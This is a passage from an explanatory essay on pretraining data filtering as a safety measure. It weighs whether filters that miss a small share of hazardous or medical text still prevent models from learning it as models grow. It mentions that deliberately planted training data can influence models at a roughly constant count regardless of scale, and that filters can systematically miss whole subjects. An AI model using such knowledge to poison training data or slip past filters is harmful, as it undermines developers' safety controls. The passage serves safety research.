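The title overstates what the experiment can show about rare material, because the lowest nonzero dose was 0.6%, sixty times the base rate in the running example.

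### Rarer dangers and larger models

Medicine is not a rare subject either, since Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of their documents as medical. Whether their results carry over to a much rarer subject depends partly on whether how much a model learns from unwanted text is tied to that text's share of the training data or to its total amount.

Take a model with 521 million parameters, trained on about 10 billion tokens, of which 10% are medical. If the filter misses 1% of the medical text, the model reads 10 million medical tokens. At the same miss rate, a far larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.01% are dangerous, would read 10 million dangerous tokens. The number is the same, but it is a thousand times smaller as a share of the training data.

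The image experiment suggests that the share matters more, and *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) supports this with tests that mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times, probably because a small model has limited capacity and gains more by using it for the web text. But the share needed for learning falls as models grow, and the change from remembering almost nothing to remembering most of the biographies is sudden. A test on a small model could therefore show that it learned nothing from the text the filter missed, while a larger model trained on the same mixture would remember most of that text.

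Deliberately planted text is harder to guard against. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of planted items needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

In the medical experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if more capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Results on real hazards are mixed so far. Some filters greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but one applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

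Labels are also harder to obtain for larger models. Rathi and Radford relied on annotating models far more capable than the ones they were training, but the developer of the most capable model has no such annotator. Their classifier also detects text *about* medicine, which may differ from the text that makes a model good at medicine. A passage on general laboratory technique could be correctly labelled "not medical" and still teach a model part of the skill.

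Finally, they flipped labels at random, but real filters are more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as documents in a language the classifier handles poorly. If the 1% of dangerous documents that the filter misses are all the documents on one subject, the model can learn that subject as well as it would have without a filter.
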